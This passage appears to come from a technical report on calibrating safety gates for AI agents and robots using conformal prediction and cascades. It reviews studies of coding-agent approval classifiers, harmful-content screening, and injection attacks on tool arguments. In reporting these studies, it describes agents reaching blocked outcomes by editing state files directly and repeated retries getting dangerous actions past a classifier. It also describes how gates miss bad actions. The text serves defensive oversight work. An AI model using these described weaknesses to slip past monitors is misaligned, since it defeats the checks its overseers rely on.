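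The proposition doesn't limit how many failures the gate misses, because calibration used only successful runs. Even a gate with random scores would satisfy it. With α = 10%, that gate would flag 10% of successful runs and 10% of failures, so it would miss 90% of failures. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point about prediction sets, which keep their coverage with a random score but become too large to be useful.

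An operator who has labelled examples of bad actions can instead limit the share of bad actions that the gate misses. With 20 examples and a 10% limit, the threshold is the second-lowest of their scores, and the gate flags any action that scores at least that high. When a new bad action is ranked with those 20, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks. The gate can miss it only if it ranks lowest or second-lowest, so the miss rate is at most 2/21, or 9.5%.

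The two limits can conflict. Suppose the second-lowest bad action scores 0.08 and the second-highest good action scores 0.26. A threshold of 0.08 keeps misses within their limit but flags too many good actions. Raising it to 0.26 reduces the false alarms enough, but then too many bad actions are missed. The operator has to accept a higher rate of one error or find a score that better separates good actions from bad ones.

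In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) bound the miss rate of an alarm for unsafe quadcopter flight. A person watches recorded or simulated flights and stops any that look unsafe. The system stores the state in which each stopped flight ended. During a new flight, it raises an alarm when the current state is within a threshold distance of a stored one. The method sets this threshold from the distances among the stored states, so it doesn't need a separate calibration set.

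The guarantee covers the whole flight because every unsafe flight ends in an unsafe state that is exchangeable with the stored ones. If the system raises no alarm during an unsafe flight, it has missed that final state, which happens with probability at most α. But the first alarm may not come until the final state, when it could be too late to recover. The person can leave more time to recover by stopping flights earlier during labelling.

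In one test, a single annotator watched 200 simulated flights toward a gate and judged 45 unsafe. Feldman and colleagues fitted the system on 30 unsafe flights at a time, enough for a miss limit of about 3.2%, and tested it on the rest. Average miss rates stayed below their targets with all four ways of compressing the camera images. Each check, including compression, took 0.4 to 23.8 milliseconds.

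Acting on the alarms can make the calibration out of date. Feldman and colleagues used the stored failures to steer a simulated quadcopter away from obstacles its planner didn't account for. With the original planner, the quadcopter crashed in 52% of flights. When the planner treated the suspected unsafe region as forbidden, it crashed in 32%, because it now hit corners of the obstacles that the stored failures didn't cover. Switching to a backup controller that steered toward past safe flights reduced crashes to 14%. A language-model agent could cause the same problem if it tried another way to do the task each time the gate blocked a command.

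### Robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction can also produce a set of plausible actions, which gives the gate a rule for when to ask a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner called KnowNo that works this way. A language model proposes four next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five in a multiple-choice question, and its probability for each letter serves as the confidence in that option.

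For calibration, people label the correct option in each of several hundred scenarios. The uncertainty score is one minus the model's confidence in the correct option, and the conformal rule turns these scores into a minimum confidence. At run time, the prediction set contains every option whose confidence is at or above that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.20 and someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the model's confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.30 for the metal bowl, both are in the set and the robot asks which one the person meant. If its confidence is 0.90 for the plastic bowl, only that bowl is in the set and the robot goes ahead without asking.

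If people always answer correctly, the robot chooses a wrong plan only when the correct option is missing from the set, so the calibration directly limits planning failures. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues use the lowest confidence in a correct option over the whole sequence, which is equivalent to using the highest uncertainty in a run. They also allow for an unlucky calibration set. With 400 scenarios, being 99% sure of reaching an 85% target requires aiming for average coverage of about 89%.

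Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, and the other moved or threw away objects in an office kitchen. The researchers compared KnowNo with a method that added options until their probabilities reached a set total, which they tuned to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

| | Sorting food | Kitchen tasks |
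|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Success without help | 38% | 51% |
| Success with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| KnowNo asked for help | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 67% of trials |
| Comparison method asked for help | 72% of steps, 100% of trials | 81% of trials |

KnowNo roughly doubled the success rate on the sorting task, but only 8% of the trials ran without help. A robot with a 58% chance of asking for help at each of three steps would complete about the same share of trials without it. The researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous, so a robot with clearer instructions should need less help. The kitchen robot fell short of its target, probably because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and holds only if the robot can carry that plan out.

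These help rates also show why coverage is a poor guide to reviewers' workload. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) distinguishes the rate at which a prediction set misses the correct answer from the rate at which an agent escalates. The guarantee limits only the miss rate, which nobody can measure at run time without the correct answers, although the escalation rate is easy to observe. When Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain letters, the system still met its planning target but asked for help in 86% of the kitchen scenarios instead of 67%.

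KnowNo can't tell when the robot lacks the skill to carry out a plan. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, address this with uncertainty-aware policy steering. The robot's policy generates ten possible action sequences, and a world model (a network that predicts what the robot would see next) simulates the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words, and another chooses among the descriptions and a "none of the above" option. The prediction set determines what happens next:

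- If it contains one action sequence, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks the user to clarify the instruction.
- If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls, and the corrections become training data.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 pairs of starting scene and instruction, half of them ambiguous, and aimed for 85% coverage. On a task of putting a cup in one of two bins, the base policy succeeded in 35% of trials with ambiguous instructions. An uncalibrated version of the verifier raised this to 50%, asking for clarification raised it to 65%, and training on the corrections raised it to 80%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials.

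The method also needed less human control. In the cup task, people intervened for 6% of the steps, counting each clarifying question as one step. They intervened for 10% when a person decided when to take over and 16% when disagreement in an ensemble triggered the request. On a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26% respectively.

After retraining, the robot succeeded in 85% of trials on the cup task, counting clear and ambiguous instructions equally, but only about 73% on the block task. The guarantee assumes that the simulated outcomes and their descriptions are correct, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower result to the world model simulating precise contact poorly. Simulating ten futures also takes far more computation than the scores in earlier sections. The robot ran the check two or three times per task, so this work doesn't show that the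 method takes little enough computation to run on every movement.

### Limiting the harm from accepted runs

Conformal risk control extends the method from a yes-or-no error to any loss between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses, as long as a more permissive threshold never lowers it. For n labelled cases, the operator picks the largest threshold λ for which

(1 + Σ Lᵢ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on case i if the gate uses threshold λ. The extra 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new case.

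Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply this to complete agent runs. Each step j gets a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, and they combine these into

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_T)

where T is the number of steps. Three steps with scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 give 0.32. The loss is 1 if the gate accepts a run in which something went wrong, and 0 otherwise. With 199 audited runs and a 5% limit, the operator can raise the threshold until the gate accepts nine bad runs, since (1 + 9)/200 = 5%.

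This limits the share of all runs that are both accepted and bad. The failure rate among accepted runs can be much higher. If the gate accepts 40 of the 199 runs and nine of those 40 are bad, 22.5% of the accepted runs fail even though the system meets its 5% limit.

The combined score can only rise during a run, so a gate could stop a run as soon as the score exceeds λ. But Opoku and Banahene count the loss as zero whenever the system intervenes. If an agent deletes a database at step 3 and the gate stops it at step 5, the run would count as safe. For irreversible actions, the operator should set the loss to 1 whenever a bad action takes effect before the stop. Raising λ still can't reduce this loss, so the same rule applies.

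### Separate budgets for sensitive arguments

A single limit for a whole tool call can hide errors in its most dangerous parts. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) study attacks in which text from an email or web page changes the arguments of an agent's call. Such text may legitimately influence the body of a message, but it shouldn't determine the recipient, a password or a command.

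About 12% of the arguments in their data were targets, such as a recipient or a payment account. Suppose 1,000 arguments include 120 targets and the gate lets through ten violations. The overall violation rate is 1%, but if all ten are in target arguments, the rate for targets is 8.3%. If a type of argument makes up a share p of the total, an overall limit of α guarantees only that the violation rate for that type is at most α/p. In one test, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, within the limit of 10%, but the gate let through every target argument that an attacker had changed.

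Rahman and colleagues therefore calibrate a separate threshold for each type of argument. If one argument scores too high, the gate can replace it with a trusted value or escalate it without rejecting the rest of the call. They had 145 to 531 calibration examples of target arguments for each model, enough for a 1% limit. Credentials appeared at most 22 times, too few for even a 4% limit. They pooled credentials with targets and commands, but the resulting 1% limit applies only to the pool as a whole.

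The table shows averages for six language models on recorded agent runs. The middle row shows a simplified version of PACT, an existing defence that traces where each argument came from. It also assesses each argument separately, but it has no adjustable risk limit. Utility is the share of tasks the agent would still complete if the gate rejected every flagged call.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Utility | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
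|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Simplified PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
| Separate conformal thresholds | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

The separate thresholds stopped every attack but removed most of the agent's utility. Replacing flagged arguments with trusted values raised utility to 25.2%, compared with 32.3% for the simplified PACT. The score compares each argument with the untrusted text and the user's request. Its AUROC was only 0.71, so a strict limit makes the gate flag many harmless arguments. The score also measures outside influence, so it wouldn't catch an agent that picked the wrong recipient on its own.

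Most of the benefit came from separating the argument types. When Rahman and colleagues applied thresholds to new models and attacks without recalibrating, fixed thresholds for each type met the 2% limit in every test, as the conformal ones did. After recalibration on the new data, the conformal thresholds met the limit in 97.5% of tests and the fixed ones in 89.4%.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

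Split conformal prediction keeps the same threshold until someone recalibrates it. Gibbs and Candès introduced a method that updates after every decision in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). For a gate that limits false alarms, the update after each good action is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where α is the long-run target, αₜ is the value the gate currently uses to choose its threshold, and γ is a step size. The error errₜ is 1 if the gate flagged the good action and 0 if it let the action run.

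With a 10% target and γ = 0.02, a false alarm lowers αₜ from 0.100 to 0.082, which raises the threshold. Each good action that passes increases αₜ by 0.002, so nine of them cancel out one false alarm. If the scores drift upward and false alarms become more common, the threshold rises until the average false alarm rate returns to 10%.

The operator must therefore find out after each decision whether the action was good. This is easy for a forecast of tomorrow's temperature but hard for an agent's actions. If the gate blocks a command, nobody learns whether it would have been harmless unless a reviewer checks it. If the command runs, an error may go unnoticed for days. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so the false alarm rate can be far above the target for a while after a change.

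Later work tries to shorten that period. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out that much of the original theory assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of reference scores, although both should be updated when the data change. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) argues that most existing methods still adapt slowly and proposes a faster method.

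Adaptive methods work better where feedback arrives on a schedule. Gao, Wang and Yu used one in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty for Continuous Agent Evaluation* to forecast quality scores for 50 AI agents from signals collected every hour. Their prediction intervals widened by 35% after new agent releases and then narrowed again. However, they forecast the overall quality of agents, and feedback on that is much easier to get than feedback on the outcome of each action.

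### What calibration costs

Once the threshold is set, the gate makes one comparison per action. Setting it requires sorting the calibration scores, which takes well under a second even for thousands of cases. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), which uses the method to locate the step where a group of agents went wrong, describes the computation as trivial once the scores exist. Versions that search or reweight the calibration examples for every input, such as the one Gohil and colleagues tested on storage requests, need more computation. KnowNo's running time comes from its language-model calls. Ren and colleagues also tried a score based on 20 randomized prompts, which took 20 times as long.

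Most of the work is in collecting and labelling the calibration cases. Limiting false alarms requires confirmed good actions or successful runs, which are usually plentiful. To limit misses to 1%, you need 99 confirmed failures. If only 100 of a day's million actions are bad, that means finding nearly every bad action from that day.

The operator also has to recalibrate when the scores change. Yuan and colleagues did this after each round of retraining because the policy then proposed different actions. If an operator updates an agent every month and reviewers need five minutes to confirm that an action was good, 100 new calibration cases take them more than eight hours a month.

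## Passing doubtful actions to a slower check

A gate with a single threshold treats an action that scores slightly above it the same as one that scores far above it. A cascade uses two thresholds, like the ends of Xia and Bouganis's window. Actions that score below the lower threshold run, the gate blocks those that score above the upper one, and the rest go to a slower check. That check can be a person, a language model that reads the command, or another model in an ensemble, as in Xia and Bouganis's tests.

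Suppose the thresholds are 0.10 and 0.40 for the ten invented actions from the first example. Five actions run immediately, and the gate blocks the merger of two customer records, which scored 0.45. The configuration change, the cancelled job, the archived invoices and the email go to the second check. If that check is always right, it approves the configuration change and the archiving and stops the other two. The cascade then lets seven of the ten actions run and catches two of the three mistakes. It still wrongly runs the deletion, which scored 0.05, and wrongly blocks the harmless merger, because neither action reaches the second check.

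An operator can avoid errors like the blocked merger by removing the upper threshold and sending every action that scores above the lower one to the slower check. High scores are usually rare, so this adds few slow checks. Several of the systems below work this way.

### Average cost and longest wait

If the first check costs c₁ per action, the second costs c₂, and the gate escalates a share p of actions, the expected cost per action is

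c₁ + p·c₂

The formula works for time, computation or money. Suppose the first check takes 10 milliseconds and 5% of actions go to a second check that takes two seconds. The average delay per action is 0.01 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.11 seconds.

| Added delay | Fast check only | Slow check on every action | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average action | 0.01 s | 2 s | 0.11 s |
| Median action | 0.01 s | 2 s | 0.01 s |
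| Slowest 5% of actions | 0.01 s | 2 s | 2.01 s |
| Average task of 40 actions | 0.4 s | 80 s | 4.4 s |

Actions wait 0.11 seconds on average, but 95% wait 0.01 seconds and the 5% that are escalated wait 2.01 seconds. If escalations are independent, 87% of 40-action tasks have at least one, and about 5% have five or more, which adds up to a wait of at least ten seconds in total.

Someone using a coding agent might hardly notice such delays. But during a two-second check, a robot that makes 50 decisions a second would miss 100 of them, and a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second would travel 2.4 metres. A robot has to slow down or stop while it waits, unless the check can finish between decisions.

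The formula also assumes that the second check can start immediately. An operator whose agents take 1,000 actions a second and escalate 5% of them would send 50 a second to the second check, so about 100 two-second checks would be in progress at any time. If unfamiliar tasks raised the escalated share to 20%, the operator would need capacity for about 400 checks at once. With less capacity, doubtful actions would have to queue.

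### Mistakes that never reach the second check

Let m₁ be the share of bad actions that the first check lets run, and m₂ the share of escalated bad actions that the second check approves. If the gate escalates everything above the lower threshold, its total miss rate is

m₁ + (1 − m₁)·m₂

If the first check misses 20% and the second misses 10% of what reaches it, the cascade misses 28%. A perfect second check would lower this only to 20%.

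The main advantage of a cascade is that the false-alarm rates of its checks multiply rather than add. If the first check escalates 5% of good actions and the second blocks 4% of those, the cascade blocks 0.2% of good actions.

The operator should therefore choose the lower threshold by deciding how many bad actions the first check may miss. This can mean sending many actions to the slower check. The table assumes the same equally wide bell curves as the earlier calculation of reviewers' workload.

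| AUROC of the first check | Good actions escalated if it may miss 5% of bad ones |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | 74% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

Summed token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76 on function calls in the test by Ye and colleagues. If the first stage could miss only 5% of bad actions, using this score would avoid only about a quarter of the second checks. To keep that limit while escalating only 5% of good actions, a cascade needs a first score that separates good actions from bad ones very well. An operator could accept more misses for actions that are easy to undo.

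### Cascades that screen conversations

The best-documented cascades screen conversations for harmful requests or answers. Kramár and colleagues sent the uncertain cases from their cyberattack probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost.

The error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade was about as accurate as Flash and much cheaper. One reported version sent 8% of prompts to Flash. If those prompts cost the average amount, this would cost about 1/12 as much as running Flash on every prompt, so the 1/50 figure must come from a different setting or from sending Flash cheaper prompts than average.

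Escalating more prompts eventually made the cascade less accurate, presumably because the probe was right about some prompts that the language model got wrong. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost level. An operator therefore can't assume that the larger model is always right, and has to test the second stage as carefully as the first.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and compares four designs.

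| Design | Share sent to a second stage | Computation (previous generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for prompts and answers | none | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | none | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | about 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

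The computation formula explains most of the difference between the last two rows. The small classifier uses about a third as much computation as the larger one. With 10% of traffic escalated, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the computation needed to run the larger classifier on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that total. The probe uses almost no computation, so its system needs only the 0.055 for the second stage, about eight times less, as in the table. The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but part of that saving came from newer models and faster software.

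The predecessor, as first published, added 23% to the compute needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of production traffic. The final system refused 0.05% in a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The cascade doesn't explain all of this drop, since the previous-generation system in the table refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the final system.

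The final system also keeps the probe's score after escalating an exchange, giving it a weight of 0.55 and the second classifier's score 0.45. In tests on recorded attacks, the errors of a probe and a classifier were more independent of each other than those of two classifiers, so combining a probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to get past the final system. That is a lower rate than for the other designs, but a rate based on one case is very uncertain.

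Cascades can save much less computation when the second stage handles more cases. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probes used about a millionth of the computation of language-model monitors, but combining the two in a cascade typically cut computation only two- to threefold for the same accuracy. Running a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor on the 40% of cases where the probe was most uncertain worked as well as running it on all of them. With p at 40%, the saving can't exceed 60%, even if the first stage uses no computation.

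At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes are better suited to use as a first filter, where a false alarm only triggers another check.

Their rule for choosing doubtful cases would also need to change for a live gate. It escalated the cases closest to the median probe score, which made sense because half of the test cases were high-stakes. If only one action in 10,000 is bad, the median action is ordinary and harmless, so the rule would send ordinary actions to the second check instead of doubtful ones. A live gate needs thresholds based on the scores of known good and bad actions.

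### Approving a coding agent's commands

Several companies now run an automatic check before their coding agents execute certain commands. In Anthropic's auto mode, a language model does this check in up to two stages. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no with a single token, under instructions to block the call when in doubt. If it blocks the call, it gets the same input again in the second stage, with instructions to reason before deciding. Only the final instruction changes, so the server can reuse almost all of its work on the prompt.

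| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed 95% of the false alarms, but it also approved about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

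In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Without the explanations, the agent can't argue for a bad action, and leaving out tool output removes most instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. Including the omitted text made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But without that text, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

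Auto mode did much worse in an independent stress test. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 system-administration tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk wasn't. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe ones. The test was deliberately hard, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, but it shows how much the rate depends on the tasks.

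About 37% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. The classifier missed 70% of the unsafe actions it checked and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Together, the two miss rates imply that of every 100 unsafe actions, about 36 skipped the classifier, 45 got its approval and 19 were caught. The gap was largest in cleanup tasks. When the expected command-line tool wasn't available, the agent often achieved the same effect by editing the system's state files directly. A better classifier can't catch those edits unless the first rule sends them to it.

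Anthropic has since improved the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that the classifier had missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses a sandbox as its first stage. This is a restricted environment in which the agent can edit certain files and run local commands but can't, for example, reach the internet. A separate agent reviews requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

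- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review.
- 713 went to the reviewing agent, which approved them.
- 7 went to the reviewing agent, which denied them. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of these cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. As with auto mode, these rates cover only the actions that reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent could do harm inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it.

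Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They don't give a miss rate. The classifier can open files before it decides, because a command such as `python script.py` may be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. Each file it opens makes the check slower.

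None of these accounts gives the delay in seconds. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions only a possible "small impact" on delay and cost, and OpenAI monitors the added delay but doesn't publish it. Gomes and McPeak found that models set to reason less weren't always faster, because some used more time and tokens when they struggled to understand the policy or the command. Gomes and McPeak chose a small model with enough reasoning to decide cleanly, and ran it over the agent's existing connection to the server to avoid another round trip.

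All three systems use fixed rules or a sandbox, rather than an uncertainty score, to choose which actions to review. A probe could replace Anthropic's single-token first stage, as one replaced the small classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' system. But that system's large savings came from screening conversations, and results from a probe trained to spot weapons questions are weak evidence of how well one would spot a mistaken command.

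### Sending hard cases to a larger model

A second stage can also propose a better answer instead of only approving or blocking the first one. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) paired a small Llama model with GPT-4o to answer questions. In each round, the small model generates its reasoning and an answer. GPT-4o receives both, marks the answer as right or wrong, and gives its own answer without writing out any reasoning. A small trained network then accepts one of the two answers or starts another round, for at most four rounds.

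This differs from an ordinary cascade because the large model runs on every question. It saves money because input tokens cost less than output tokens, and GPT-4o generates only a few words. A gate can save money the same way if a strong model processes a long history and outputs one token, as Anthropic's first stage does.

Si and colleagues used conformal prediction to set the network's threshold. On 200 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts, their method cost 6.6 cents at 90% coverage, compared with 9.2 cents at 92% coverage for a method with fixed uncertainty thresholds.

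The 90% coverage figure doesn't mean that 90% of a gate's actions would be right, because a gate has to run one action, while the method returned 2.35 answers per question on average. A question counted as covered if any of those answers was right, or if neither model produced the right answer in any round.

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues use KnowNo's rule to decide when a debate among three different language models should ask for help. The system averages the models' probabilities for each possible answer and builds the prediction set from these averages. If the set is empty, the case goes to a separate review.

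The rule is useful when the models agree on a wrong answer, because a system that only waits for agreement would act on it. With a 5% error limit, the rule stopped the system from acting on 81.9% of these answers on a set of academic multiple-choice questions. It also led the system to act on two wrong answers that it wouldn't otherwise have acted on. A debate among three models takes far too much computation to run on every action, so it would make more sense as the second stage of a cascade.

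### Blocking, quitting and asking a person

All three coding systems tell the agent why an action was blocked and let it look for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task. But retrying also gives the agent several chances to get a bad action through. If a classifier missed a random 17% of dangerous attempts, an agent that kept trying would get one past it within three attempts 43% of the time.

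Anthropic's auto mode therefore stops the agent after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, and asks the user. If the agent is running in an automated process with no user to ask, the process ends. Codex also stops after repeated denials.

Agents can also quit on their own. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* tested 12 language models on ToolEmu, a set of tasks in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. When the prompt explicitly told the agents to quit if they weren't confident, their safety scores rose by 46% on average, while their helpfulness scores fell by 1%.

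Such an instruction adds almost no computation, so it is worth including, but it depends on the agent detecting its own uncertainty. Quitting partway through a task can also cause more trouble than finishing it, for example if the agent has deleted an old index but not yet built the new one. The operator should put the check before the first irreversible step, or give the agent a way to undo its earlier actions.

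Some actions should go straight to a person whatever their score. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, when Codex asks to control an app on the user's computer, the request still goes to the user. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work, but switches it off and checks each call by hand when the agent is working on production infrastructure.

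The operator also has to decide what happens if the person or the second model doesn't answer in time. For a database deletion, the safe default is to wait, since the data will still be there tomorrow. A robot may not be able to wait. A wheeled robot can usually brake and stand still, but a quadcopter has to hover or land, and a robot arm holding something heavy has to put it down before it can switch off. The robot therefore has to be able to complete its safe stop without the policy whose action the gate has just blocked.

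## Testing the gate on long runs and changed conditions

A gate that does well on individual test actions can still interrupt too many good runs or miss the few actions that matter most. The operator therefore has to test it on whole runs, under new conditions, and on rare actions and harmful actions that the agent takes confidently.

These tests are easiest if the gate scores every action but blocks none. Lin and colleagues point out that when an estimator stops a run, it also determines which later steps anyone can observe. If an agent's actions could do harm, it should run in a simulated environment during the test.

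### How false alarms add up over a run

If a gate flags 1% of good actions and its false alarms are independent, a run of 50 good actions has a 60.5% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finishing without a false alarm, so the gate interrupts 39.5% of such runs. To interrupt only 5% of them, the gate would need a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per action.

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. An oddly named folder might raise the score at every step that mentions it. The average is still 50 × 1% = 0.5 false alarms per good run, but

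share of good runs interrupted = false alarms per run / false alarms per interrupted run

If false alarms are independent, an interrupted run has 1.27 of them on average. If clustering raises that to five, the gate interrupts only 10% of good runs. Testing actions one at a time can't show whether false alarms cluster. The sample size is the number of runs, not actions. If a gate interrupts five of 100 good test runs, the true interruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11.3%.

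Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, tested an alarm on whole runs of an agent that operates a desktop computer. Each step gets a risk score Sₜ based on signals such as unusual delays, unexpected screen changes and phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning. The alarm keeps a running total:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − 0.5)

Scores of 0.2, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.1 give totals of 0, 1.0, 2.0 and 1.6. One slightly odd step has no effect, while several in a row push the total towards the threshold.

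The agent solved 290 of 361 tasks. With a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of successful runs, the alarm flagged 6.6% of them and caught 42% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. An alarm based only on the number of tokens written so far caught 34% of the failures at the same limit. Handing the task to a stronger planning model when the alarm went off raised the number of solved tasks to 305.

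### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated run

Multiplying an agent's confidence at each step can give a wrong estimate of the run's chance of success, even if every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to show why.

Suppose an agent has to get two steps right, and both succeed if the same fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 50% is correct for each step, and multiplying the two gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If step 1 instead succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, each confidence is still correct and the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

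For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independent steps give 81%, while a correlation of 0.5 gives 85.5%.

Lin and colleagues measured this effect in ALFWorld, the simulated household, where a planning program can check whether a step moved the agent further from its goal. For one model, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would complete them without such a mistake, but 62% did. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

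Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the chance of an error-free run if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. But few long runs are free of mistakes, so there is little data for estimating the later factors. Agents can also recover from mistakes, so the chance of an error-free run isn't the chance of completing the task. When there are enough completed runs, calibrating the score directly against their outcomes is simpler.

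### Stated confidence over runs of up to 50 steps

Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the task. Two models answered HotpotQA questions in at most six steps, and two did ALFWorld chores in at most 50. The baseline predicted success from the step number alone.

In the table, the gap is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. A positive gap means overconfidence. For ALFWorld, "early" means the first ten of the 50 steps and "late" means the last ten.

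| Model and task | Runs | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 0.591 | 0.562 | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | better than step number | 0.495 | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 0.533 | 0.755 | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 0.293 | 0.768 | +30 | +83 |

Stated confidence clearly beat the step number only for Gemini. On the chores, the step number did much better because successful runs finished early while failing ones continued towards the limit. Llama's stated confidence was worse than guessing, since it tended to be higher in runs that failed.

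All four models became more overconfident late in the run, though Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 answers. Averaging over all steps can hide this. Suppose an agent always states a 60% chance of success, but 75% of its early answers come from runs that succeed and only 30% of its late answers do. If there are two early answers for each late one, the average success rate is 60% and the agent looks perfectly calibrated.

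The gap for Qwen2.5-32B similarly rose from −17 points at the first step to +32 at the sixth, while its overall calibration error was 0.125. Recalibrating on all the steps together cut that error to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. The operator should therefore report the gap separately for early, middle and late steps, with its sign and the number of runs used to calculate it.

A baseline can also look better than it is by using the final length of the run, which a live gate can't know. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in simulated robot tasks. All 262 failures continued until the time limit, so counting the robot's decisions over the whole run gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000. A monitor that measured how long the arm had barely moved scored 0.979 on complete runs but only 0.637 when limited to the early part of each run.

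### Whether the alarm comes in time

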